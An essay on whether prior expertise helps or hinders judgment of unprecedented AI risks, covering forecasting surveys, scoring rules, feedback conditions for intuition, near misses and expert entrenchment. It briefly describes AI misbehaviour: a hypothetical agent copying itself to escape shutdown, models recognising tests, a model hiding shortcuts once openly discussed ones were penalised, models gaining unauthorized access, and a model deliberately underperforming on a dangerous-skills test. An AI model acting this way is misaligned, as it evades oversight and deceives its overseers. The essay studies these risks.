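# Does Prior Expertise Help or Hinder Judgment of Unprecedented AI Risks?

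## What is being judged, and by whom

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for estimates where measurements are missing. Researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) for more than a decade. They ask computer scientists, policy staff, security specialists and experienced forecasters how likely advanced AI is to cause serious harm, how bad the harm would be and when it might come. Governments have to plan for these harms even though some have never occurred. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

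Someone who has spent a career building AI systems may judge unprecedented risks better because they know how such systems fail, or worse because they look only for failures they have already seen. The same goes for someone with a career in computer security or government. Whether experience helps or hinders may depend on what exactly the person has to judge.

### Four judgments in one answer

Someone who calls AI dangerous has made several judgments at once. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separated three of them for engineers who were then arguing about nuclear reactors. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer to the opening question is a scenario s, with a probability p and an amount of damage x, and the risk is the entire list of such triplets:

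R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They disliked the popular formula "probability times consequence" because a single product makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. The list also needs a date, since a 1% chance by 2030 is a different claim from a 1% chance by 2100. In a Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis, the simplest definition of risk is the probability that a system fails within a given time frame.

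Judging an AI risk involves noticing that a way of failing exists and estimating its probability, severity and timing. These four judgments draw on different knowledge. A machine learning researcher may spot a technical flaw that others would miss and still have little idea how a power company or a health ministry would cope once the flaw did damage. Experience can therefore improve one judgment while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

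Most surveys don't test whether respondents can notice a risk, because whoever wrote the questions has already identified the risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks, which an earlier team had distilled from 1,725 documented ones. The ratings show how worried the participants were about each risk, but cannot show whether anyone had noticed a danger missing from the list.

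Critics of reactor safety studies had similarly complained that they were worried about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category called "other" to every list. Analysts could then ask how probable that category was, given that nothing in it had happened yet. The resulting estimate accounts for unlisted scenarios but doesn't identify what to guard against. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the incomplete list is the central weakness of current risk analysis for the most advanced AI. It says that analysts have neither observed nor anticipated many of the dangers, and that the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, makes the gap worse.

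People use the word "catastrophic" for events of very different severity. Saeri and colleagues applied it to harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. Assuming no new safety measures, their participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at about 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. At least part of this gap comes from the different definitions rather than from disagreement between the two groups. Saeri and colleagues also describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

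### Risks without precedent

Online crime is an AI-related risk with a long record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. A forecaster can use those figures to set a base rate, which is how often or how much something has happened before, and then adjust it for what AI might add. Estimating from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand is called taking the outside view.

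Loss of control offers no such start. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) takes its definition from the International AI Safety Report: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its servers for months, and the agent copies itself to rented machines abroad and pursues an aim its owners never intended. The engineers who try to shut it down cannot find every copy. Nobody has a past case of this to study, so there is no base rate either. What engineers learned from the failures of older software may not carry over, because that software could not make plans or hide from its operators. A novel failure mode is a way for an AI system to cause harm that has no earlier case to learn from or count.

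Laboratory tests fill only part of the gap, so someone still has to use judgment. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades existing experiments on how well they measure what they set out to measure, and rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak. The low rating reflects immature testing methods, and the study warns against reading it as a finding that the risk is small.

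How unprecedented a risk looks also depends on how one describes it. There are past cases of "a new technology kills a great many people" but none of "an AI agent escapes its owners." Forecasters who prefer the broader description will therefore start from a base rate, while others see none to start from.

### The people consulted

Technical experts have extensive experience building or studying machine learning systems. They know how developers train a model and where it tends to fail. Security professionals defend computer systems and institutions against intruders, and they habitually ask what a determined attacker would try. Policy professionals work in or around government, where they learn how officials, companies and courts behave under pressure. Risk specialists study severe harm from advanced AI professionally. Many of them also have technical training, so the categories overlap.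 Most risk specialists chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics, and they need no prior knowledge of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and to top performers on a public forecasting site.

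Forecasting studies usually contrast superforecasters with "domain experts", meaning participants recruited for knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record. The label covers different groups in different studies. Most early surveys recruited experts who had published at leading AI conferences, as does the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has also asked about human extinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues began in June 2025, recruits more broadly. Its 339 experts at launch were computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy staff. LEAP has no separate category for security professionals or risk specialists, so readers cannot separate either group's forecasts from the expert median.

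A survey's results depend on who answers as well as who is invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection bias among the persistent weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing effects (the wording of a question changes the answer) and anchoring (people stay close to the first number they see). Of the 719 computer scientists on LEAP's recruitment list, 61 had completed a survey by the time of the launch paper. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the group they had set out to survey, and the headline results held. Reweighting corrects for traits that researchers can observe, such as career stage, but it would not correct for respondents being more worried or more excited about AI than equally senior colleagues who did not reply.

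The Delphi study contains a small hint that experts judge risks differently outside their own field. Participants rated severity only for risks within their expertise, but could choose their top three concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may be more salient to them, or that the severity scale may have missed something people care about. Their data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

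### How to score a probability

Kaplan and Garrick use a lottery to explain what a probability means for an event that can happen only once. Someone blindfolded is about to draw one coupon from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence that person should have that the number will be 632 or lower. People can have the same degree of confidence about a horse race or a reactor. The probability describes their state of knowledge but doesn't show whether that knowledge is any good.

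Calibration is one test of that. A person is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely occur. Crowds of forecasters can do well on this test. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Forecasts on four platforms generally matched the observed rates, although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

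The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on accuracy. In its common form it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions, and it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. Suppose it rains on half of all days in a town. One forecaster says 50% every morning and scores 0.25. Another says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and is right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score of 0.09 and is far more useful to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The score also gives people a reason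 to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%. LEAP ties part of its participants' pay to scoring rules with this property.

Scoring forecasts requires known outcomes, preferably many. Suppose one person gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, another gives 10%, and none occurs. Their Brier scores, where 0 is perfect, are 0.0004 and 0.01. Both are close to perfect, and we learn little from them about which person understood the danger better.

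### What the panel forecast in 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP put questions of this kind to its experts, to superforecasters and to members of the public. One asked whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it came at all, had an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 31% chance by that year, though medians do not combine exactly.

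The panel also answered a question about a global catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million, within a five-year period. They answered it under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The middle column below, which is not conditional on either scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

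| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the risk estimate therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Suppose someone accepts the panel's figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, considers only the two scenarios. They would put the overall risk at 4% if they thought rapid progress had a one-in-four chance, and at 8% if they thought it had a three-in-four chance. Even an expert who understands well how a catastrophe might unfold will misjudge the risk if they misjudge the pace of AI progress.

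In the written reasons that came with their forecasts, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into action before then. Skill at building models does not obviously help to resolve this dispute about severity and politics.

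The experts and superforecasters came close on the smaller event, but that is no reason for comfort. The causes participants named most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, and both infrastructure failures and cyberattacks have long histories. Agreement has been much rarer on harms without a history. The two groups were far apart on AI in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

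### Five views

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about the most basic matters, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). People hold five competing views on whose judgment of AI risks to trust. Some psychologists would trust intuition only where people have had regular and clear feedback on their judgments, which those who judge AI catastrophe have not had. Others warn that experience narrows people's thinking, so that veterans fit a new danger into an old pattern or miss it. Defenders of technical experts reply that only people who know how AI systems work can tell a real failure mode from an imaginary one. Advocates of generalist forecasting would rather rely on people with a proven record of accuracy, whatever their field. Some sceptics think that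 nobody's estimates for such events are good enough to use.

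## Why expert intuition needs feedback, and where AI gives little

The view that intuition deserves trust only where people get regular and clear feedback owes most to the psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman. Klein had spent much of his career studying how well firefighters and other professionals decide under pressure, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement and found less of it than they expected. They still differed in temperament, but they agreed on when a professional's intuition is worth trusting.

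### Two research traditions

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, which studies experts at work. It grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. Later researchers estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Klein found something similar when he studied the commanders of fire crews. They usually thought of only one option, though he had expected them to compare two. They recognized the kind of fire, an action came to mind, and they imagined carrying it out before giving the order. If they saw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they turned to another only when adjusting did not work.

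Nurses in intensive care units for newborns gave the school one of its best examples. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they had been using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those seen in infected adults.

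Kahneman's school, known as heuristics and biases, started from evidence less flattering to experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In a later review of 136 such comparisons, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

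As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. After watching and interviewing each candidate, he felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this unfounded confidence the "illusion of validity".

Kahneman and Klein reconciled these findings using a definition from Herbert Simon, who had worked on the chess studies. Simon defined intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. A nurse recognizes a sick baby in much the same way as a child recognizes a dog. Intuition can go wrong if the situation contains no reliable cues, or if the person has never had a chance to learn them.

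### Regular environments and practice

Kahneman and Klein therefore proposed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must have stable relationships between cues and what happens next. The person must also have learned those relationships through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

A stock trader gets plenty of practice and sees the outcome within hours, but learns little from it because the market price already reflects any useful public information. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class, citing Tetlock's study of political experts. A fire crew in a burning skyscraper may have the opposite problem. Buildings collapse for regular physical reasons, but if the heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged, the crew may never have seen that kind of fire. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many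 hands, but they improve because the better bet pays off more often over thousands of them.

An expert's confidence is no substitute for these conditions. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can produce a firm opinion. People can't tell a skilled intuition from a guess by how sure they feel. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. If one AI researcher feels certain that catastrophe is close and another feels certain that the idea is absurd, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their certainty. Kahneman and Klein would ask instead where either researcher could have learned to make such a judgment.

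The psychologist James Shanteau had sorted professions in a similar way in 1992. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The successful group mostly deals with things that stay the same or follow known laws, and it soon finds out when it is wrong, while the other group mostly predicts what people will do.

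Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein called this "fractionated expertise" and thought it was the rule in most professions. The usual question of whether AI experts are reliable is therefore too broad to answer. A researcher may be excellent at predicting whether a model will train properly but no better than a newcomer at predicting whether its successors will escape control. Neither the researcher nor the public can easily tell where the researcher's skill ends.

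Kahneman and Klein drew different lessons from this. Kahneman worried about professionals who apply real knowledge to a task it does not fit and remain confident. Klein pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, perhaps because they face consequences for their errors. He also considered it part of expertise to recognize when a case fits no familiar category. An experienced engineer might therefore be right that a model is behaving strangely but have no sound basis for saying how likely a bad outcome is.

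### Kind and wicked learning environments

Robin Hogarth, another psychologist of judgment, calls a learning environment "kind" when feedback is prompt and clear, and "wicked" when it is delayed, ambiguous or distorted. Larrick and Feiler's example of a kind environment is weather forecasting. A forecaster gives a chance of rain, finds out within a day whether it rained, and repeats this daily for years. In one study from the 1970s, it rained 90% of the time when forecasters had put the chance at 90%.

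Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century hospital doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and many of them fell ill as he had predicted. This prompt, clear feedback made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

Feedback can also mislead when it is incomplete. A manager sees how the people she hired perform but not how the applicants she rejected would have performed, so she cannot tell whether her criteria work. A shopkeeper who sells out knows that demand exceeded the stock but not by how much. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which this missing information led people to underestimate average demand, even when they had training in the subject and money at stake.

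AI developers face versions of both problems. If a company withholds a model because its testers think it dangerous, nobody learns what the model would have done in public. If a warning leads a government to act in time, the harm never comes and the warning looks like a false alarm. Steps to make a model behave well can also corrupt the evidence about whether it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalized shortcuts the model openly discussed. The penalty made open discussion rarer, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose. Someone who judged progress by the model's written reasoning would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

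### A formula for the limits of judgment

Psychologists have a way to separate what an expert knows from how predictable the world is. In the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik, a judge never sees the outcome directly and has to view it through a set of cues. Suppose a researcher looks at 100 AI models before testing and guesses how each will score on an exam. The cues are the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computing power used. A statistician then fits two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the actual scores as well as possible, and the other predicts the researcher's guesses. The lens model equation connects them:

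r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the guesses and the actual scores.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the actual scores and the best formula for them.
- Rs is the researcher's consistency, the correlation between the guesses and the formula that best imitates them. It falls when someone gives different answers to similar cases.
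- G is knowledge of the cues, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the researcher gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero when the researcher knows something useful that the formulas miss, such as a cue nobody listed.

A knowledgeable and fairly consistent judge might have G = 0.9 and Rs = 0.8. With C set to 0 for simplicity, the judge's accuracy in a predictable environment with Re = 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. If Re drops to 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.22, even though the judge's knowledge and consistency haven't changed. The share of the variation in outcomes that the judgments account for, which is the square of this correlation, falls from about 42% to about 5%.

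More training would not help much, because even a judge who weighted every cue perfectly and consistently would reach only 0.3 in the less predictable environment. Larrick and Feiler therefore treat predictability as a limit on what any expert can achieve over time.

The equation also explains an odd result that Kahneman and Klein describe. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician and tried it on new cases. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula always gives the same answer for the same case, so its Rs is 1. For the judge above, raising Rs to 1 would lift accuracy from 0.65 to 0.81 in the predictable environment and from 0.22 to 0.27 in the less predictable one.

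Experts judging unprecedented AI risks would have to rely on C. C is positive if their insight into how the systems work goes beyond the listed cues, and it adds most to accuracy where those cues predict least. With C = 0.3, the judge's accuracy would rise from 0.65 to about 0.73 in the predictable environment, but from 0.22 to about 0.39 in the unpredictable one. These figures don't show whether anyone has such insight. Every term in the equation comes from comparing judgments or cues across many cases, and all but Rs require known outcomes, so nobody can calculate those terms for AI catastrophe. Nor can anyone replace the experts with a formula, as banks have done with loan officers, because a formula also needs many similar cases.

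### What a quiet record proves

Ten years of wide AI use without a catastrophe would give the experts who expected none less feedback on their judgment than people sometimes assume.

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year and one year does not affect the next. The probability of ten years without one is (1 − p)¹⁰. A common statistical convention is to reject any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

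p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten quiet years are therefore still consistent with an annual risk of up to about 26%. The true figure could also be zero, since the calculation only shows which risks the record cannot rule out. Someone with other good reasons to think the risk is small may still think so, but the record adds little support. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% by the same method would take 298 quiet years.

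Even the 26% figure holds only if the systems stayed the same. A decade in which companies replaced their models every few months, and gave them more access each time, is closer to a series of short trials of different systems. If only the last year resembles the next one, the record is consistent with an annual risk of up to 95%. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic bases one argument that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely on its experience with earlier models. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. The argument from experience is reasonable for a model much like the last one, but it weakens as the differences between models grow.

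A record may also show few incidents because nobody noticed them. A global catastrophe would hardly go unnoticed, but the smaller incidents from which people might learn can. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

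Missed incidents raise the upper bound further. If investigators detect incidents in only half of the years when they occur, ten years with no detected incidents are consistent with an annual rate of up to about 52%.

### How near misses teach false safety

A system that has never failed has often come close to failing. These near misses should be valuable where disasters are rare, but people don't always draw the right lesson from them.

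In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged the rings on several earlier flights. Engineers had not expected this when they designed the joint, but each safe return gave them another reason to treat damage of that size as acceptable, and the range they accepted grew. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing. They could not prove it from the flight record, and managers went ahead.

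In Vaughan's account, the people who knew the joint best followed the procedures but changed their idea of what was normal, one flight at a time. She rejected the claim that managers had knowingly broken the rules. A newcomer who saw the damaged rings might have been more alarmed. The engineers had plenty of experience and prompt feedback, but they could not tell from the shuttle's safe return how close it had come to being lost.

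Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested the effect experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people, including some from NASA, to evaluate the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but people rated the manager about as highly when only luck prevented failure as when the mission clearly succeeded, and higher than when it failed. In another task, participants chose whether to keep driving a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses took the risk more often, apparently because they treated luck as evidence that the danger was smaller.

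In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more careful when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less careful when it looked like one that people had avoided. Anthropic's four incidents allow either reading. One engineer may see evidence that investigators eventually catch such problems, while another may see that a test meant to be sealed off had reached real systems for months without anyone knowing. Each engineer's reading will affect their next estimate, and the incidents alone do not settle which is right.

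### Which AI tasks give good feedback

Some of the work AI experts do meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions well. The table compares six tasks by how soon people learn whether they were right, how clear the answer is, and how much that answer would teach them about novel failure modes. The entries describe typical cases.

| Task | Speed of feedback | Clarity of feedback | Relevance to novel failure modes |
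|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Minutes to days | High: the fix works or it does not | Low: covers faults that show up during training |
| Forecasting a benchmark score | Weeks to years | High once the score is out | Low to medium: concerns what a model can do, not what it will do |
| Finding a software flaw | Hours to weeks | High if an attack works, low if none is found | Medium: covers ways in which an AI system might break in or out |
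| Judging a safety evaluation | Months, or never | Low: a model may pass because it is safe or because it recognized the test | High, if the answer were available |
| Predicting a government's response | Months to years | Medium: the action is public, the reasons are open to dispute | Medium: past responses were to smaller or different events |
| Estimating the chance of loss of control | No case so far | Low: smaller incidents allow several readings | Direct, but there is nothing to learn from yet |

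The tasks with the best feedback tend to be the least relevant to the question people most want answered. An engineer who has fixed a thousand training runs has good reason to trust her intuition about the next one. But judging the risk of losing control of AI is a feedback-poor task, meaning that people seldom learn whether their judgments were right, or learn late or ambiguously. Her success with training runs may make her more confident about that risk without making her more accurate.

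Safety evaluations let researchers test for distant risks today, but the results give no feedback on whether the tests themselves are any good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safe or has only taught them to do well on the tests.

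Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into the same difficulty in an outside review from October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would indicate low risk either way, Anthropic's staff would learn very little from years of reassuring results.

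That review was fairly light and relied only on the company's own report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had more access and saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If people with this much data cannot be sure whether a threshold has been crossed, more years in the job will not necessarily make them better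 at judging it.

### Does the argument reach beyond intuition?

Kahneman and Klein asked when to trust intuitive judgments, but experts who warn of AI catastrophe, or dismiss it, usually offer arguments about what training rewards, what a capable system would need to reach its aims, and how its operators might stop it. People can work out that a reactor can explode without having seen it happen, and the standard example of such reasoning is nuclear physicists' calculations about events that had never happened. If conclusions about AI follow from a sound theory, a lack of practice at intuitive judgment should not count against them.

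The objection is correct but incomplete. The two conditions apply to recognition, and a valid proof is just as good if it is its author's first. Experts also don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. Larrick and Feiler stress that people learn collectively. For example, people can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them, and pilots practice rare emergencies in simulators. Someone who studies AI safety can draw on decades of experiments by others.

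Collective knowledge depends on somebody having received feedback. For centuries, doctors learned bloodletting from respected teachers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on a formula for how investments might fail together, but it left out how falling house prices could cause many mortgages to default at once. Bankers who used it were reasoning explicitly from theory, and they were wrong in the situation that mattered most. A theory is trustworthy when it has succeeded in cases where it could have failed, and theories about how highly capable AI systems will behave have had few such tests.

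Explicit reasoning also relies on intuition when someone needs a number. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, all of which must hold. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 59% for the whole argument, while someone who gives each step 70% arrives at 17%. Both use the same logic, so the difference comes entirely from five judgments of the kind that need feedback. Knowing the rules of probability doesn't protect people from errors in such judgments. In the first study of the heuristics and biases school, trained statisticians, two of whom had written textbooks, chose unsuitable sample sizes for experiments because they relied on intuition instead of calculating.

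Theory is therefore most useful where it can replace a judgment or make one testable. A researcher who makes a claim about what training does to a model can test it in a small experiment and learn from the result within weeks. Claims about whether a company would notice a problem in time, or whether a government would act, may not be testable until an event like the one in question happens. So an expert might have good reason to think a certain failure is possible, and some tested knowledge of what would make it more likely, but their final probability estimate would still be mostly a guess.

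## How experience can hide new kinds of failure

An expert's intuition about familiar problems is trustworthy when she has learned under regular conditions with good feedback. According to the entrenchment view, the same learning can make her slow to notice a new kind of problem. Entrenchment is the loss of flexibility that can come with experience, when familiar ways of seeing a problem block others.

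Suppose an AI model's score on a test of dangerous skills drops after an update. An engineer who has seen a hundred such drops looks for a broken grading script or a corrupted file, and she usually finds one. This time the model has recognized the test and answered badly on purpose. If she finds a small bug that could explain the drop, she will probably fix it and stop looking, because the explanation is reasonable and she has no sign that it is incomplete. A newcomer without a list of usual causes might ask why the model did worse only on the dangerous questions.

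### Why knowledge resists revision

Psychologists trace entrenchment to schemas, mental structures that link pieces of information by cause, effect and purpose. Larrick and Feiler illustrate this with a paragraph of vague instructions about arranging things into groups and not doing too many at once. Most people remember little of it, but those told beforehand that it describes doing laundry recall the main steps in order. Experts' schemas for their own field let them pick out the few cues that matter and reach a diagnosis quickly.

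The same selectivity also leads people to give little attention to information that does not fit a schema, and sometimes to remember things the schema suggests but that were never there. In one experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, American football fans easily learned animal names that were also team names, such as falcons and colts. They also falsely remembered panthers and eagles, which were not on the list.

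Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, used the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a high level of stability in a person's schemas for their field. Stable schemas speed up routine work because experts do not have to rebuild their understanding each time, but each success also gives them another reason not to revise it. Larrick and Feiler conclude from Dane's work that experts may be good at small improvements on what they already know but find radical departures harder.

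Dane argued that entrenchment is not inevitable, because it also depends on a person's task environment and on where they direct their attention. People whose work keeps changing have to revise their schemas, and people who regularly attend to matters outside their field have other ways of seeing a problem. Two researchers with twenty years in the same field could therefore differ a good deal in how entrenched they are. This argument is theoretical, so its strength depends on experiments that others have run.

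### A good answer that blocks a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars that held 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the largest, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. The same method worked for the first five problems. It also worked for the next two, but those had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3, for example, they could get 20 by filling the first and pouring off 3. More than 80% of the participants kept using the long method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five problems.

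Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Solving five puzzles does not make someone an expert, so in *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) looked for the effect in strong chess players. They showed each player a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. One solution was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every serious player learns early. A less familiar sequence won in three moves. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter solution did. A group of weaker players saw only the second position.

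| Skill level | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short solution with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International master | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none of those tested had found it.

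All of the players said they had looked for a shorter solution, and those who failed to find it looked for about as long as those who succeeded. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, used an eye tracker to explain the failures. While candidate masters believed they were searching for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter solution. Without their being aware of it, their first idea had directed their attention to evidence that fitted it.

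None of these experiments tested judgments of AI risk, so applying them to AI is an inference. They suggest that resolving to keep an open mind would not help the engineer with the falling test score much, because she would probably search among the usual causes again. She might do better to fix the bug and rerun the test. If the score stayed low, that would rule out her familiar explanation, just as moving the bishop ruled out the players' familiar solution.

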